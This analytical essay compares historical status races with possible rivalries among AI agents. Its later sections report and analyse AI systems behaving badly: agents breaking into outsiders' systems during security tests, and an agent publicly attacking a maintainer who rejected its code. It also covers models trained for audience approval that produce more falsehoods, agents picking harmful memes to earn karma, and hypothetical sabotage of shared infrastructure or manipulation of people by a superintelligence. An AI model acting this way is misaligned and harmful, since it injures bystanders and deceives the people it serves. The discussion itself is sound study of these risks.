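Charles of Navarre invited Guillaume Cale, the peasants' leader, to his camp at Mello to discuss a truce. When Cale arrived, Charles's men seized him, tortured him and cut off his head. They did not think the rules of chivalry applied to a peasant.

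Those rules gave a knight a good chance of surviving defeat. If he surrendered, his captor would normally keep him alive until his family paid a ransom, because a dead knight brought no ransom and the captor might be the prisoner next time. These reasons were weaker for a villager, who could pay little and was unlikely ever to hold a knight captive. In 1355 the English ransomed merchants as well as knights, which suggests that the ability to pay mattered at least as much as noble birth. Even knights were not always protected. At Agincourt in 1415, Henry V of England ordered his men to kill their prisoners when he feared another attack.

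Ransoms could also make people who had not fought in a war pay for it. The English set the ransom of King John II of France at 3 million gold écus, and his government taxed salt, wine and other goods to raise the money. The French paid only part of the sum, but peasants contributed to it whenever they bought salt. Philippe de Commynes, a diplomat who served the Duke of Burgundy and then the King of France, wrote more than a century later that John had ruined his subjects to buy his freedom.

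### The Peace of God

Churchmen had tried much earlier to make fighting men spare outsiders. In 989, bishops meeting at Charroux in western France cursed anyone who robbed a church, stole livestock from peasants or other poor people, or attacked an unarmed cleric. Similar councils followed over the next few decades, in a movement historians call the Peace of God. Crowds gathered around the relics of saints, and lords swore oaths to keep the peace.

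The exceptions in these oaths show what lords were unwilling to give up. In an oath that Bishop Warin of Beauvais drew up in 1023, a knight promised not to seize peasants or merchants, hold them for ransom or take their animals. He also promised not to destroy mills or take the grain in them, except on his own land or while on campaign. So a knight could burn a windmill in a war like that of 1355 without breaking this promise.

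A related movement, the Truce of God, restricted when anyone could fight. A council at Toulouges in 1027 banned fighting from Saturday evening until Monday morning, and later councils moved the start of the ban to Wednesday evening.

It is hard to tell how well any of this worked, since no one counted stolen cattle and historians disagree about how violent the period was. The councils kept issuing the same rules, which suggests that lords kept breaking them. The Church's main penalties were excommunication and the interdict, which stopped religious services throughout a lord's lands and so punished his peasants too. In 1038, Archbishop Aimon of Bourges tried force, making every man over fifteen swear to fight those who broke the peace. According to the chronicler Andrew of Fleury, this militia burned a castle with 1,400 people inside. A local lord then routed the militia, and 700 clergy died.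 The numbers are probably exaggerated, but the campaign failed to protect bystanders.

The rules were more likely to work where a strong ruler adopted them, as Duke William of Normandy did in 1047. At Narbonne in 1355 there was no such ruler to appeal to. When two envoys from the Pope came to arrange a truce, the Prince's side turned them away and told them to apply to his father.

### England during the Wars of the Roses

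A century later, two branches of the English royal family, Lancaster and York, fought a series of civil wars over the throne. Commynes believed that ordinary people had largely escaped harm. He wrote that England had enjoyed a "peculiar mercy above all other kingdoms", in that war had not laid waste to the country, its people or its houses, and its misfortunes had fallen on the soldiers and above all on the nobles. He also reports that Edward IV, the first Yorkist king, told him that whenever he was winning a battle, he mounted his horse and shouted to his men to save the common soldiers and kill the gentlemen.

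Commynes was well placed to hear about these wars. He knew Edward, had met Lancastrian exiles at the Burgundian court, and often visited the English garrison at Calais. But he had not watched the English battles, and Edward had an obvious interest in appearing merciful. Commynes also praised England for sparing its people in order to contrast it with France, where he thought kings taxed people without their consent and let unpaid soldiers live off the villages.

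Other evidence supports much of what he says. Slovaronline's *Commons (Common People) and the Wars of the Roses*, a reference entry, notes that the Earl of Warwick ordered his men to spare the opposing commons at Northampton in 1460, and that the English countryside saw very little destruction, although English armies had systematically devastated the French countryside. Gillingham argues in *The Wars of the Roses* that the battles involved far fewer men than people had assumed, and that England was a society organised for peace except in Northumbria and along the Scottish border. A summary of his book, *Wars of the Roses*, quotes him calling England "the most peaceful country in Europe".

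Watts (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on the wars, cites a well-known estimate that they involved a year or less of active campaigning, and says the courts and local government kept working through almost all of the conflict. He also warns against minimising the wars, which included at least twelve battles over more than forty years. For half a century, hardly any king could be confident of keeping his throne.

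Some people in Edward IV's England thought the common people had suffered badly. *Edward IV Playboy or Politician* (2021) quotes the chronicler John Warkworth, who wrote that people had hoped for prosperity and peace under Edward, "but it came not". Warkworth complained of "great loss of goods among the common people" through repeated taxes and battles. Many of the soldiers who died were commoners too. Johnson objects to the modern habit of playing down the violence and points to the Battle of Towton in 1461. Chroniclers described it as a mass slaughter and put the dead at 28,000, though modern historians tend to think the number was much lower.

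World History Encyclopedia reports that many areas saw no fighting, while soldiers pillaged parts of Northumberland and Wales. So Commynes was broadly right about houses and farmland in most of England, but his account leaves out the taxes, the commoners who died as soldiers, and the worst-hit regions.

### Did the need for support protect the commons?

One explanation for this restraint is that both sides needed the commons. Commoners served as jurors, constables, tax collectors and militiamen, so they knew how to organise and could make trouble for a ruler they disliked. In 1450, rebels in Kent demanded that the Duke of York lead a reform of the government, and York later took up their complaints. Reviewing a book by the historian Michael Hicks, Watts (2012) argues that York and Warwick stirred up popular anger for their own ends but also faced constant pressure from the commons to meet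 their demands. In the terms used above, $s$ was large, because a claimant who burned villages would lose people he needed.

If this explanation is right, an army that plundered should have suffered for it. That seems to have happened in early 1461, when Queen Margaret's northern army plundered Yorkist towns on its way south. She won a battle at St Albans, but Londoners had heard about the plundering and would not let her army into the city. She withdrew to the north, and Edward entered London and became king within weeks. But he also had an army nearby, so fear of plunder may not have been the only reason London chose him.

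The English record in France complicates the explanation, because wanting to rule people was evidently not enough to protect them there. Edward III claimed to be the rightful king of France, yet his son, the Black Prince, burned the villages of people the family hoped to rule. Commynes noticed that the English nobles who killed one another in the civil wars came from families that had earlier plundered much of France. Timing may explain why the English behaved differently in France. A claimant in England needed taxes, recruits and entry to London within months, whereas the Prince could burn Carcassonne and return to Bordeaux.

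Other explanations fit the English evidence too. Short campaigns gave armies less time to strip the countryside. A winner could also have Parliament confiscate a defeated lord's estates through an act of attainder, and an intact village was worth more to its new owner. These explanations are compatible, and one series of civil wars is too little evidence to tell how much each mattered.

The nobles fared much worse than they would have in France. According to World History Encyclopedia, the wars killed half the lords of England's 60 noble families. A captured French knight was worth a ransom, but a captured lord who had a claim to the throne, or an army that backed a claim, could return to fight if he was released. The wars were about who should rule and how, so they are poor evidence about rivals who want only rank. But they do show that the same class of fighters could spare bystanders in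 one war and ruin them in another, depending on what they stood to lose by each choice.

### Elephant seals

Rivals can harm a bystander even when neither gains anything by it. Male elephant seals fight on the beaches where females give birth and nurse their pups. Gogan (1977), in *A Review of the Population Ecology of the Northern Elephant Seal*, describes how the males establish a hierarchy each winter through threats, fights and chases. A male can weigh more than 5,000 pounds and a newborn pup weighs about 65, so a male that charges a rival can crush a pup in his path.

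Biologists have measured how many pups die in several colonies:

| Colony | Species | Years | Share of pups that died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Año Nuevo Island, California | Northern | 1968–72 | 14.2% |
| San Nicolas Island, California | Northern | 1970–71 | about 4%, soon after birth |
| Marion Island, Southern Ocean | Southern | 1990–99 | 3.8% on average |

*Pup mortality in southern elephant seals at Marion Island* (Pistorius, Bester and colleagues, 2001) reports that pup mortality there varied from 1.6 to 7.3 percent.

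Fights between males caused only some of these deaths. *Male-male Competition and Reproductive Success in Elephant Seals* calls competition among males a major cause of death before weaning. But *The Cost of Living in a Seal Harem* (Le Boeuf, 2021) attributes most pup deaths to separation from the mother. Storms can separate them, and so can males that trample pups or harass nursing females. Neighbouring females also bite pups that are not their own.

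At Año Nuevo, adult males crushed or bit to death about 40 percent of the orphaned pups that died in their first month. If the same share applied to all the pups that died there, males would have killed nearly 6 percent of those born. That is a rough guess, because the figures for Año Nuevo are inconsistent. Gogan also reports that 40 percent of pups lost their mothers and that 70 percent of these orphans died within a month, which would mean that 28 percent of all pups died, twice the total in the table. The figures may come from different seasons or different groups of pups.

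On Marion Island, more southern elephant seal pups died in small harems than in large ones. Pistorius and colleagues attributed these deaths to young, inexperienced males who controlled the small harems and crushed pups, according to *Harem choice and breeding experience of female southern elephant seals influence offspring* (McMahon and Bradshaw, 2004). But small harems also had more first-time mothers, who were worse at rearing pups, so the males' inexperience may not explain the whole difference.

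The seal pups die because they are small and have to be on the same beach as the fighting males. They don't compete for rank or decide who holds it, and killing one does not raise a male's rank. It may even leave him with fewer offspring, since the same male can dominate a beach for up to three breeding seasons and some of the pups may be his own. Evolution has favoured fighting because higher-ranking males mate more often, so rank is a means to reproduction.

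### AI rivals on shared infrastructure

Fights between AI agents could harm people in both of these ways. People might be harmed like the villagers if a rival agent's position depended on their work or property, or like the pups if they were merely close by.

While AI agents still needed human engineers, suppliers and customers, an agent could weaken its rival by driving those people away. Even if agents later needed machines more than people, the machines could still depend on power lines, water supplies and data networks that people use too. Suppose an agent loses 4 units of value by disabling a substation and gains 10 from the delay to its rival's cluster. The attack leaves the agent better off whether the substation also serves 50 homes or 50,000, unless the blackout hurts the agent as well.

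That exception could protect people in some places. If both rivals draw power from the same substation, neither gains much by destroying it. People are more exposed when they share a substation with only one rival, because the other can disable it without losing its own power. As each agent built its own power supply to protect itself, it would have less reason to spare the public grid.

Digital attacks can also spread far beyond their targets. In 2017, Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya through accounting software that Ukrainian businesses used. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. The hackers were acting in a conflict between states rather than competing for rank, but here too most of the victims were bystanders.

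AI agents have already harmed outsiders without competing for status. In 2026, several developers disclosed that agents in security tests had broken into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic concluded that its own models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. In these cases, the agents harmed the organisations incidentally while pursuing other goals. A status race could give agents more reason to attack one another's systems, and therefore more opportunities to break into an outsider's system by mistake.

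Other parts of the medieval comparison fit AI agents less well. The Prince could shame John of Armagnac by burning his villages because other nobles expected a lord to protect his people. If AI agents judged one another only by computing power, harming humans would not embarrass a rival, so an attacker would have one less reason to do it. An advanced agent might also be able to corrupt a rival's data without touching the power supply, whereas the Prince had no comparably precise way to attack the French king's income. Precision would protect people only if the agent chose to use it, which it would do if a narrow attack took fewer resources or if the agent had something to lose by harming people.

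Rival agents might also develop a code, such as agreeing never to delete each other's backups. Like knights, they would have reason to keep it because each might one day need its protection. Humans could fall outside such a code as easily as Guillaume Cale fell outside chivalry. Claimants to the English throne needed something from the commons, but it is unclear what agents competing only for one another's regard would need from humans.

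## How competition for regard uses up human attention

A status race could take people's attention as well as their land, money and safety, either because the competing agents wanted that attention or because their output filled the places where people read and work.

The economist Herbert Simon explained in a 1971 essay that information uses up attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015) reprints long extracts. Simon compared information to his neighbours' two rabbits, which bred until lettuce was scarce. He added that most of the cost of information falls on whoever receives it. When he suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it, the answer usually alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions.

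Agents competing for status have to pay for electricity, but they usually pay nothing for the time people spend reading their messages. Human attention therefore has no price, like the capacity to absorb waste heat, and its supply is almost fixed, like that of land.

Suppose a volunteer can read 40 submissions a week, and 30 useful ones arrive. She reads them all. Then rival agents send 90 useless ones, which she can't recognise without reading them. If she reads 40 of the 120 at random, she will reach only 10 of the useful ones. In general, a reader with time for $C$ submissions who receives $u$ useful and $j$ useless ones, more than she can read, will reach on average

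$$C \times \frac{u}{u+j}$$

of the useful ones. The senders of those she misses lose out too, although they had nothing to do with the race.

### When a race among AIs reaches people

If AI agents judged only one another, they would have no reason to seek human attention. They could compare their clusters over a private connection, and no person would have to read anything. Moltbook's agents, who gave nearly all their upvotes to a few accounts, posted on a site that people could ignore.

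Agents competing for regard use up human attention through the channels they share with people. Suppose two agents ranked themselves by how many security flaws each had found in widely used software. Even if they didn't care what any human thought of them, every report would land in some human's inbox. If they counted only the reports that humans accepted, those humans would be judging the contest without having agreed to.

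### Open-source maintainers in 2025 and 2026

AI-written submissions have overloaded many maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, and several have described the experience. No one has shown that AI agents in a status race have overloaded anyone with messages or submissions. Anyone can propose a change to open-source software by opening a "pull request". A maintainer, often a volunteer, reads it and decides whether to accept it.

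The effort needed to write proposals used to limit their number. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026) compares the old way of writing a pull request to carving it out of granite with a chisel. AI coding agents have made pull requests easy to write, but someone still has to read them.

Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes a surge in pull requests to Apache DataFusion, a database engine that he helps maintain. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Automatic tests, which usually began within a minute or two, sometimes took more than seven hours to start. Lamb had always tried to give newcomers a careful review, because a pull request showed that they had made an effort. He stopped doing this once he realised that many contributors had probably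 typed a short prompt and hardly looked at the result. When he commented on their code, some never replied and others pasted in an agent's answer, and he came to feel that they were "effectively stealing my attention".

This hurt other contributors as well. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb writes that he often took weeks to reply to longtime community members, and that two larger improvements to the software were moving more slowly than he wanted. He blames part of the delay on his habit of starting too many things at once.

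A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers suggests that the problem is common. Respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three, and burnout had become the maintainers' main worry about AI-assisted work. These figures are impressions, not counts, and they combine bad code with AI-written code that may be good. Most maintainers also agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to take part.

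Both good and worthless submissions can exhaust the people who review them. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. During 2025, people sent the project more and more worthless AI-written reports of security flaws. "We spend more time than ever to get less out of it than ever," he said in RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports, as he recounts in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

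From March, the reports became much better and kept coming faster. In *The pressure* (2026), written in May, Stenberg put the rate at four to five times that of 2024, or more than one a day. He was spending almost all his working days on them, and for the first time his wife voiced concern about his hours. On one public holiday that month, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. Two years earlier, that would have been two months' worth, according to his newsletter *Daniel's week* (18 May 2026). In the 5 June issue, he said he had apologised to other developers because the reports had kept him from reviewing their changes.

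The curl team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, recalls that the maintainers felt relieved within days. They took time off, reviewed changes that had been waiting, and returned to code they had neglected. The reports had taken up a few people's evenings, but they also made curl safer for everyone who uses it. In October, for example, the team brought a release forward because one report had revealed a serious flaw, and planned to fix 21 lesser flaws in the same release.

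These cases are not evidence that AI agents want rank. People set up most of the agents involved, and Lamb and Wiles both think that most of those people meant well. In a talk that LWN covered, Stenberg also attributed the problem to humans rather than AI. The hope of a reward probably prompted some of the reports to curl, but it can't explain every case. Hackaday's *What About The Droid Attack On The Repos?* (2026) notes that the developer Jeff Geerling offers no rewards and has the same problem.

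In one incident that looks more like a fight over standing, an AI agent proposed a change to the plotting library matplotlib, and a maintainer rejected it because the project reserves certain tasks for people. Danjou recounts in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* that the agent then researched the maintainer's coding history and published a blog post calling him insecure and territorial. The agent may have been concerned about its own standing, but it may instead have been following an instruction to get its code accepted, or imitating how people complain online. Danjou's account is secondhand and gives no evidence that would settle the question.

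AI can also do some of the reading. Three-quarters of the maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey used it to help check submissions. In Information Age's *The Australians fighting AI slop in open-source code*, the maintainer Michael Neale calls this "fighting fire with fire". By Simon's test, such systems save attention only if they spare people more reading than they create. An AI that reads 100 proposals and passes on the best five meets this test, while one that writes a long commentary on each may not. Lamb also complains that some maintainers now seem to approve changes just because an agent did, and that the code has got worse. Other projects have stopped accepting outside proposals. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) gives the examples of Flue and tldraw, whose maintainers prefer to have their own agents write the changes. This saves the maintainers' attention, but a stranger who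 has fixed a real bug can no longer send them the fix.

### Models trained to win over an audience

If humans were the judges, rivals would compete directly for their attention, and each would benefit from being more persuasive than the others. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this kind of competition affects language models. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about the news.

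For each product, politician or news story, the model wrote two competing messages. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who commented on the messages and chose between them. One version of the training taught the model to produce the message the majority preferred. A second version, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

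El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on new material, and used another language model to look for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent would mean training had made no difference.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Type of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
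| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in every case except Llama's social media posts. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in their campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media. Some of the falsehoods were small, such as a trained model's post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when an article had reported at least 78. The training did not reward lying as such, and the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. But the audience saw only the messages, so it could not catch an invented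 detail.

The persuasion also worked on people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), very close to the trained model's win rate with the simulated audience. This test did not show whether the false claims helped, since people may have just liked the style.

The increases in falsehood were mostly small in absolute terms. Qwen, for example, produced about four more misrepresentations per thousand sales pitches. The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is by pairing Llama's 4.9 percent gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation. El and Zou had no control model trained on randomly chosen messages, so the extra training itself may have caused some of the change. When they described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories,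 the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

### Ten agents competing for karma

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a penalty for harm, whereas El and Zou's experiment had no penalty for falsehood. In each round, AI agents read about a real event, chose one of several memes about it and posted it to an online community. They then earned karma under a formula based on voting patterns on real platforms. Some memes were harmful, for instance because they contained slurs or presented invented claims as fact, and the prompt included a warning that moderators might remove them.

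Ten agents competed in a tournament where they could see one another's karma. The top three chose harmful memes 22 to 23 percent of the time, while the bottom two did so 88 and 92 percent of the time. Sakib and colleagues calculated what each agent would have scored if each of its harmful choices had earned that agent's average karma for harmless humour. Nine of the ten would have finished with more karma.

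The scoring rules made this likely. A harmless meme with a base value of $b_0$ earned $6b_0$ in the community it suited best. A harmful meme with a base value of $b_h$ earned $6b_h$ there if it stayed up and lost $4b_h$ if moderators removed it. If $q$ is the probability of removal, harm pays when

$$6b_h(1-q) - 4b_h q > 6b_0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < 0.6\left(1 - \frac{b_0}{b_h}\right).$$

The median base value was 738 for harmless humour and 874 for harmful memes, so harmful memes would earn more karma only if moderators removed less than about 9 percent of them. Sakib and colleagues set the removal rate at 30 percent, so the tournament can't show whether harmful memes are rewarded more on real platforms. It does show that agents will choose harmful memes even when doing so lowers their karma, perhaps because they overestimate how popular offensive memes are.

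Penalties did not seem to change the agents' behaviour. When Sakib and colleagues raised the removal rate to 50 percent and told the agents so, harmful choices did not fall. They went from 30.3 to 36.4 percent under a neutral prompt and from 40.4 to 42.6 percent under a threatening one, both changes within the margin of error. Agents chose a harmful meme 63.3 percent of the time after a removal and 34.5 percent of the time after a clean round, but this difference does not show that punishment made them worse, because the agents that chose the most harmful memes also had the most posts removed. Even if every agent had kept to its own average rate regardless of removals, the figure after a removal would have been roughly 50 to 60 percent.

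Threatening the agents with elimination affected them more than telling them to seek a high score. In a test with three of the models, an instruction to maximise karma aggressively made no clear difference, but a rule that eliminated any agent below a karma target raised harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 percent, even when it was worded calmly. The threat of removal had also driven the hostility in Ma and colleagues' debates. Agents that compete for rank without facing elimination might therefore do less harm than these experiments suggest, although the margins of error were wide.

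### How a flood can make harm pay

Harm and success mostly rose together when the audience could not check what it read, but harm was a losing strategy when moderators removed 30 percent of the harmful posts. Whether harm helps the rivals seems to depend largely on how often someone catches it. Even when harm doesn't help them, the rivals may not notice. Developers could train agents on their scores, which might teach them to avoid harm that doesn't help them but would also teach them to use harm that does.

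Catching harmful posts takes human attention, and a race for regard can use it up. Suppose human moderators can check 300 posts a day and always recognise a harmful one. If the rivals publish 1,000 posts a day, the moderators catch 30 percent of the harmful ones, and under MemeEconomy's rules harmful posting puts a rival at a disadvantage. If the rivals publish 4,000, the moderators catch only 7.5 percent, and harmful posting typically becomes an advantage. This can happen without any rival intending it, as each posts more to keep up with the others.

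AI moderators could check far more posts. Sakib and colleagues trained a small model to block harmful choices, and it was right 97.5 percent of the time. But they also gave it a label showing each meme's category, harmful or otherwise, which made the task easier than real moderation. Its accuracy was 78 percent on an outside collection of hateful memes.

### If a superintelligence craved admiration

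A sufficiently powerful agent that wanted human admiration would not have to compete for existing human attention. Byrnes explores this possibility in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* through a debate between an imaginary pessimist and optimist.

The pessimist begins with the theory that people mostly act to gain prestige, which Byrnes considers exaggerated but partly true. A superintelligence with the same motive would look for the most effective way to be admired, so it would brainwash people into adoring it and then alter their brains to feel far more adulation than any human can today. In Simon's terms, it would end its shortage of attention by manufacturing more, and people could no longer use their minds for anything else.

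Other people can catch and shame human status-seekers who lie. The pessimist therefore thinks that Approval Reward, the innate reward for being thought well of, produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power. A superintelligence, unlike a human, could tell lies that nobody had a real chance of discovering, so nothing would hold it back.

The optimist replies that Approval Reward also makes people take pride in their own virtues. Someone who cares how a cartoon character would judge them obviously doesn't plan to brainwash the character. Byrnes gives his own honesty as another example. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, even if the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he happily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident he is right. If he cared only about approval, he would presumably mind the disagreement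 more. He concludes that he mainly takes pride in being honest and correct.

The pessimist doubts that such pride lasts without real people to answer to, since unchecked power tends to corrupt. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. This example is weak, because Lee's power had limits and he was only one man. Byrnes himself thinks some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set the system up correctly. He has more hope for pride that grows out of the system's own interests, such as a dislike of being confused, than for pride it learns by winning people's approval.

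Rivalry between superintelligences would probably make things worse. If two agents each wanted to be admired more than the other, each would have a reason to influence people first and to undo the other's influence. An agent too proud to manipulate people could lose to one that was willing to do it.

An AI that takes pride in honesty might not brainwash people but could still overwhelm them. Byrnes links his own honesty to an intense drive to share whatever he thinks he has figured out. An AI with that drive might send people only true and useful findings, but so many that they could have hardly any time for their other work, like curl's maintainers in the spring of 2026.

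## Why some status races harm outsiders and others help them

The bug reports that exhausted curl's maintainers also made curl safer. Status races can likewise harm or help outsiders. Some have left outsiders hungry, and others have given them warships, plays and scientific knowledge. The outcome seems to depend on what rivals must do to gain rank and who bears the burden.

### Hawaiian sandalwood

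Hawaiian chiefs had long shown their rank by wearing things that were rare or hard to make. When foreign ships began to arrive in the late eighteenth century, the chiefs added silks and ruffled gowns, and expected commoners to hand over any foreign cloth they obtained. American merchants traded these goods to the chiefs for sandalwood, which buyers in China used for incense and furniture.

Kamehameha I, who had united the islands by 1810, kept the sandalwood trade as a royal monopoly. After he died in 1819, his successor shared it with the higher chiefs, and their purchases became reckless. St. John's *The History, Present Distribution, and Abundance of Sandalwood on Oahu, Hawaiian Islands* lists a mirror for $800, a brass cannon for $10,000 and a ship with its cargo for $77,000. Sandalwood then sold for about $10 a picul (133 pounds), so the mirror cost more than five tons of wood. The merchants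 sold on credit, and by 1821 the royal debt had reached 22,000 piculs. That was about a year's sales in China at the height of the trade, going by the figures in Punahou Bulletin's *January 1823*.

Commoners did the work that paid these debts and received little or none of the profit. The chiefs demanded sandalwood as a tax and sent people into the mountains to cut it. The missionary William Ellis once met between two and three thousand men carrying logs on their backs. Oakley's *Very Dull & No Business Doing* cites a visitor in 1822 who thought unpaid labour had reduced the cost of production to "absolutely nothing", but this was true only for the chiefs. According to St. John, many people died of exposure in the wet, cold forests, and famine followed because no one tended the crops.

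The contest model from earlier shows why it matters who pays. Suppose that $n$ equal rivals compete for a prize worth $V$ to each, but each bears only a fraction $k$ of the cost of what it uses. Together they use resources worth

$$S = \frac{(n-1)V}{nk}.$$

Two rivals who value the prize at 2,400 use up 1,200 if they pay the whole cost. If they pay only a quarter, they use up 4,800. They still pay 1,200, and outsiders bear the other 3,600.

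The evidence that sandalwood work caused hunger is fairly good. In *Overview of Hawaiian History*, Rhodes and Greene report the anthropologist William Davenport's argument that the work left commoners too little time to grow their own food. But disease was already reducing the number of workers, and there is no reliable count of how many people starved. A British sailor who watched men cut sandalwood by torchlight one night in January 1827 found it delightful. They sang as they worked for two or three hours, though he did not understand the song.

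It is harder to say how much of the buying came from rivalry. Guns and ships helped chiefs win wars, and foreign cloth withstood rain better than Hawaiian barkcloth. Merchants also worked hard to keep the chiefs buying. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that once the wars between the islands had ended, chiefs competed through imported finery instead. Commoners saw that finery, so they may have judged the chiefs' competition as well as suffered from it.

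Ke Ola Magazine (2012) recounts that when Kamehameha realised his kingdom was starving, he ordered chiefs and commoners not to spend all their time on sandalwood. He had reason to do this because he controlled the whole trade and lived on his people's food. A chief who cut back alone in the 1820s would have bought less finery while the others went on buying.

The trade eventually depleted the sandalwood it relied on. Oakley puts its best year at 1821, when American ships sold 1,788 tons. The market was then so full that the price fell by a third within a year. Sandalwood takes about a century to reach commercial size, and by 1830 the cutters were bringing down small, crooked sticks.

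### Potlatches

On the northwest coast of North America, a family that claimed a title or privilege held a potlatch, a ceremony at which the host gave wealth to the guests who witnessed the claim. Some hosts tried to shame a rival by destroying property instead. They burned fish oil and canoes or broke "coppers", decorated copper plates that could be worth thousands of blankets. In some communities, hosts also killed slaves, who had no part in the rivalry.

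Giving wealth away could help people in need. According to Ribbonfarm (2016), the anthropologist Wayne Suttles distinguished three linked economies among the Coast Salish: food, stored wealth such as blankets, and prestige, which people earned by giving wealth away. Suttles argued that a family with extra salmon could take it to their in-laws and receive blankets in return. When the family later gave the blankets away at a potlatch, other families could use them to thank in-laws who brought food. The wish for prestige therefore helped food reach villages that had caught little.

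Scholars disagree about how much colonial trade contributed to destructive potlatches. In *Fighting with Property* (1950), the anthropologist Helen Codere argued that trade and wages gave the Kwakwaka'wakw of British Columbia far more wealth to spend on an existing rivalry, just as warfare between groups was ending. Epidemics had also killed many title-holders, which left more positions open to challenge. Philip Drucker and Robert Heizer replied that hosts rarely destroyed property and did so mainly when two people claimed the same rank. Most written descriptions date from after the trade began, so they cannot show how destructive earlier potlatches were.

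### Athenian liturgies

Classical Athens paid for some of its public services by assigning them to rich men as duties called liturgies. One man might train and costume a festival chorus, and another might fit out a warship and command it for a year. The law required liturgies, so they are evidence of rivalry only where men did more than they had to.

Many wealthy Athenians apparently spent more on liturgies, the public services they had to fund, than the law required. Lysias wrote a speech for a defendant who said he had spent more than 60,000 drachmas on them in about eight years, over four times what the law required. A skilled worker then earned roughly one drachma a day. The defendant may have exaggerated to win over the jury, but he evidently expected jurors to admire the spending. The city also encouraged competition directly, once offering a crown to the first commander to have his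 ship ready. Sponsors of winning choruses put up monuments to their victories.

Ordinary citizens benefited because they helped decide what earned rank, which made them judges rather than bystanders. They watched the plays, rowed in the fleet and sat on the juries that rich men boasted to.

The people harmed by this generosity often had no such influence. The general Nicias was famous for his choruses, which according to Plutarch never lost a contest. Xenophon reports that he also leased 1,000 enslaved men to the operator of a silver mine for a sixth of a drachma each per day, which would have brought him about 60,000 drachmas a year. The warships also harmed Athens's enemies. In 416 BC the Athenians used their fleet to besiege the island of Melos, and when it surrendered they killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

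### Races to be first in science

Scientists gain credit mainly by being the first to publish a discovery. *Social status and economic performance* (1998), a survey of economic research, gives basic research as an example of work that status can reward when markets fail to. Anyone can use a new theorem without paying, so its discoverer can't earn much by selling it. Outsiders can benefit from such work as long as someone applies it, even if they don't understand it or care who did it.

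This benefit depends on publication. In 1676 Robert Hooke announced his law of springs as a jumble of letters, which protected his claim to be first. His readers learned nothing about springs from it until he unscrambled it two years later.

Haste can also make work less accurate. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and biologists finished them faster but less accurately. The race still produced knowledge, but other scientists then had to spend time improving on the results.

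### Why harmful games might die out

The economist Roger Congleton argued in *Efficient status seeking* (1989) that societies tend to move from wasteful status games towards more useful ones, according to a summary by the psychologist Rob Henderson. Some games hardly affect outsiders, as when two climbers compete to reach the highest peaks. Others produce knowledge, entertainment or cheaper goods.

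Congleton describes two pressures that favour useful games. Outsiders have reason to suppress games that harm them, and he cites duelling, street racing and destructive potlatches as games that laws and norms eventually pushed aside. Players often prefer games that give them more than rank. A charity ball, for example, displays wealth and also raises money for a cause the guests may care about. Congleton therefore favours subsidies for useful contests in fields such as science, sport and architecture.

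He does not claim that useful games always win. The difficult case is a "macro-status" game, in which a whole society ranks people by wealth, ancestry or religious zeal. Nearly everyone is a player, so there are few outsiders to object. Someone who drops out may lose income as well as rank. People may also hide their dislike of the game because they would lose standing if they admitted it, and some punish dissenters to prove their own loyalty. A game can therefore last a long time even if most of its players resent it.

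Outsiders can suppress a status game only if they have power over its players. Hawaiian commoners had the strongest reasons to stop the sandalwood race but could not. Potlatches are a weaker example of outsiders suppressing a harmful game than Congleton suggests. Canada banned them from 1885 to 1951, but mainly because officials and missionaries wanted Indigenous people to give up their customs. The ban covered generous potlatches as well as destructive ones. Powerful outsiders evidently suppress games they dislike, whether or not those games harm anyone.

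Humans could put pressure on competing AI agents while the agents still depended on human power companies, chip factories and courts. That pressure would weaken as the agents became more self-sufficient, which is also when they would have the resources for the largest races.

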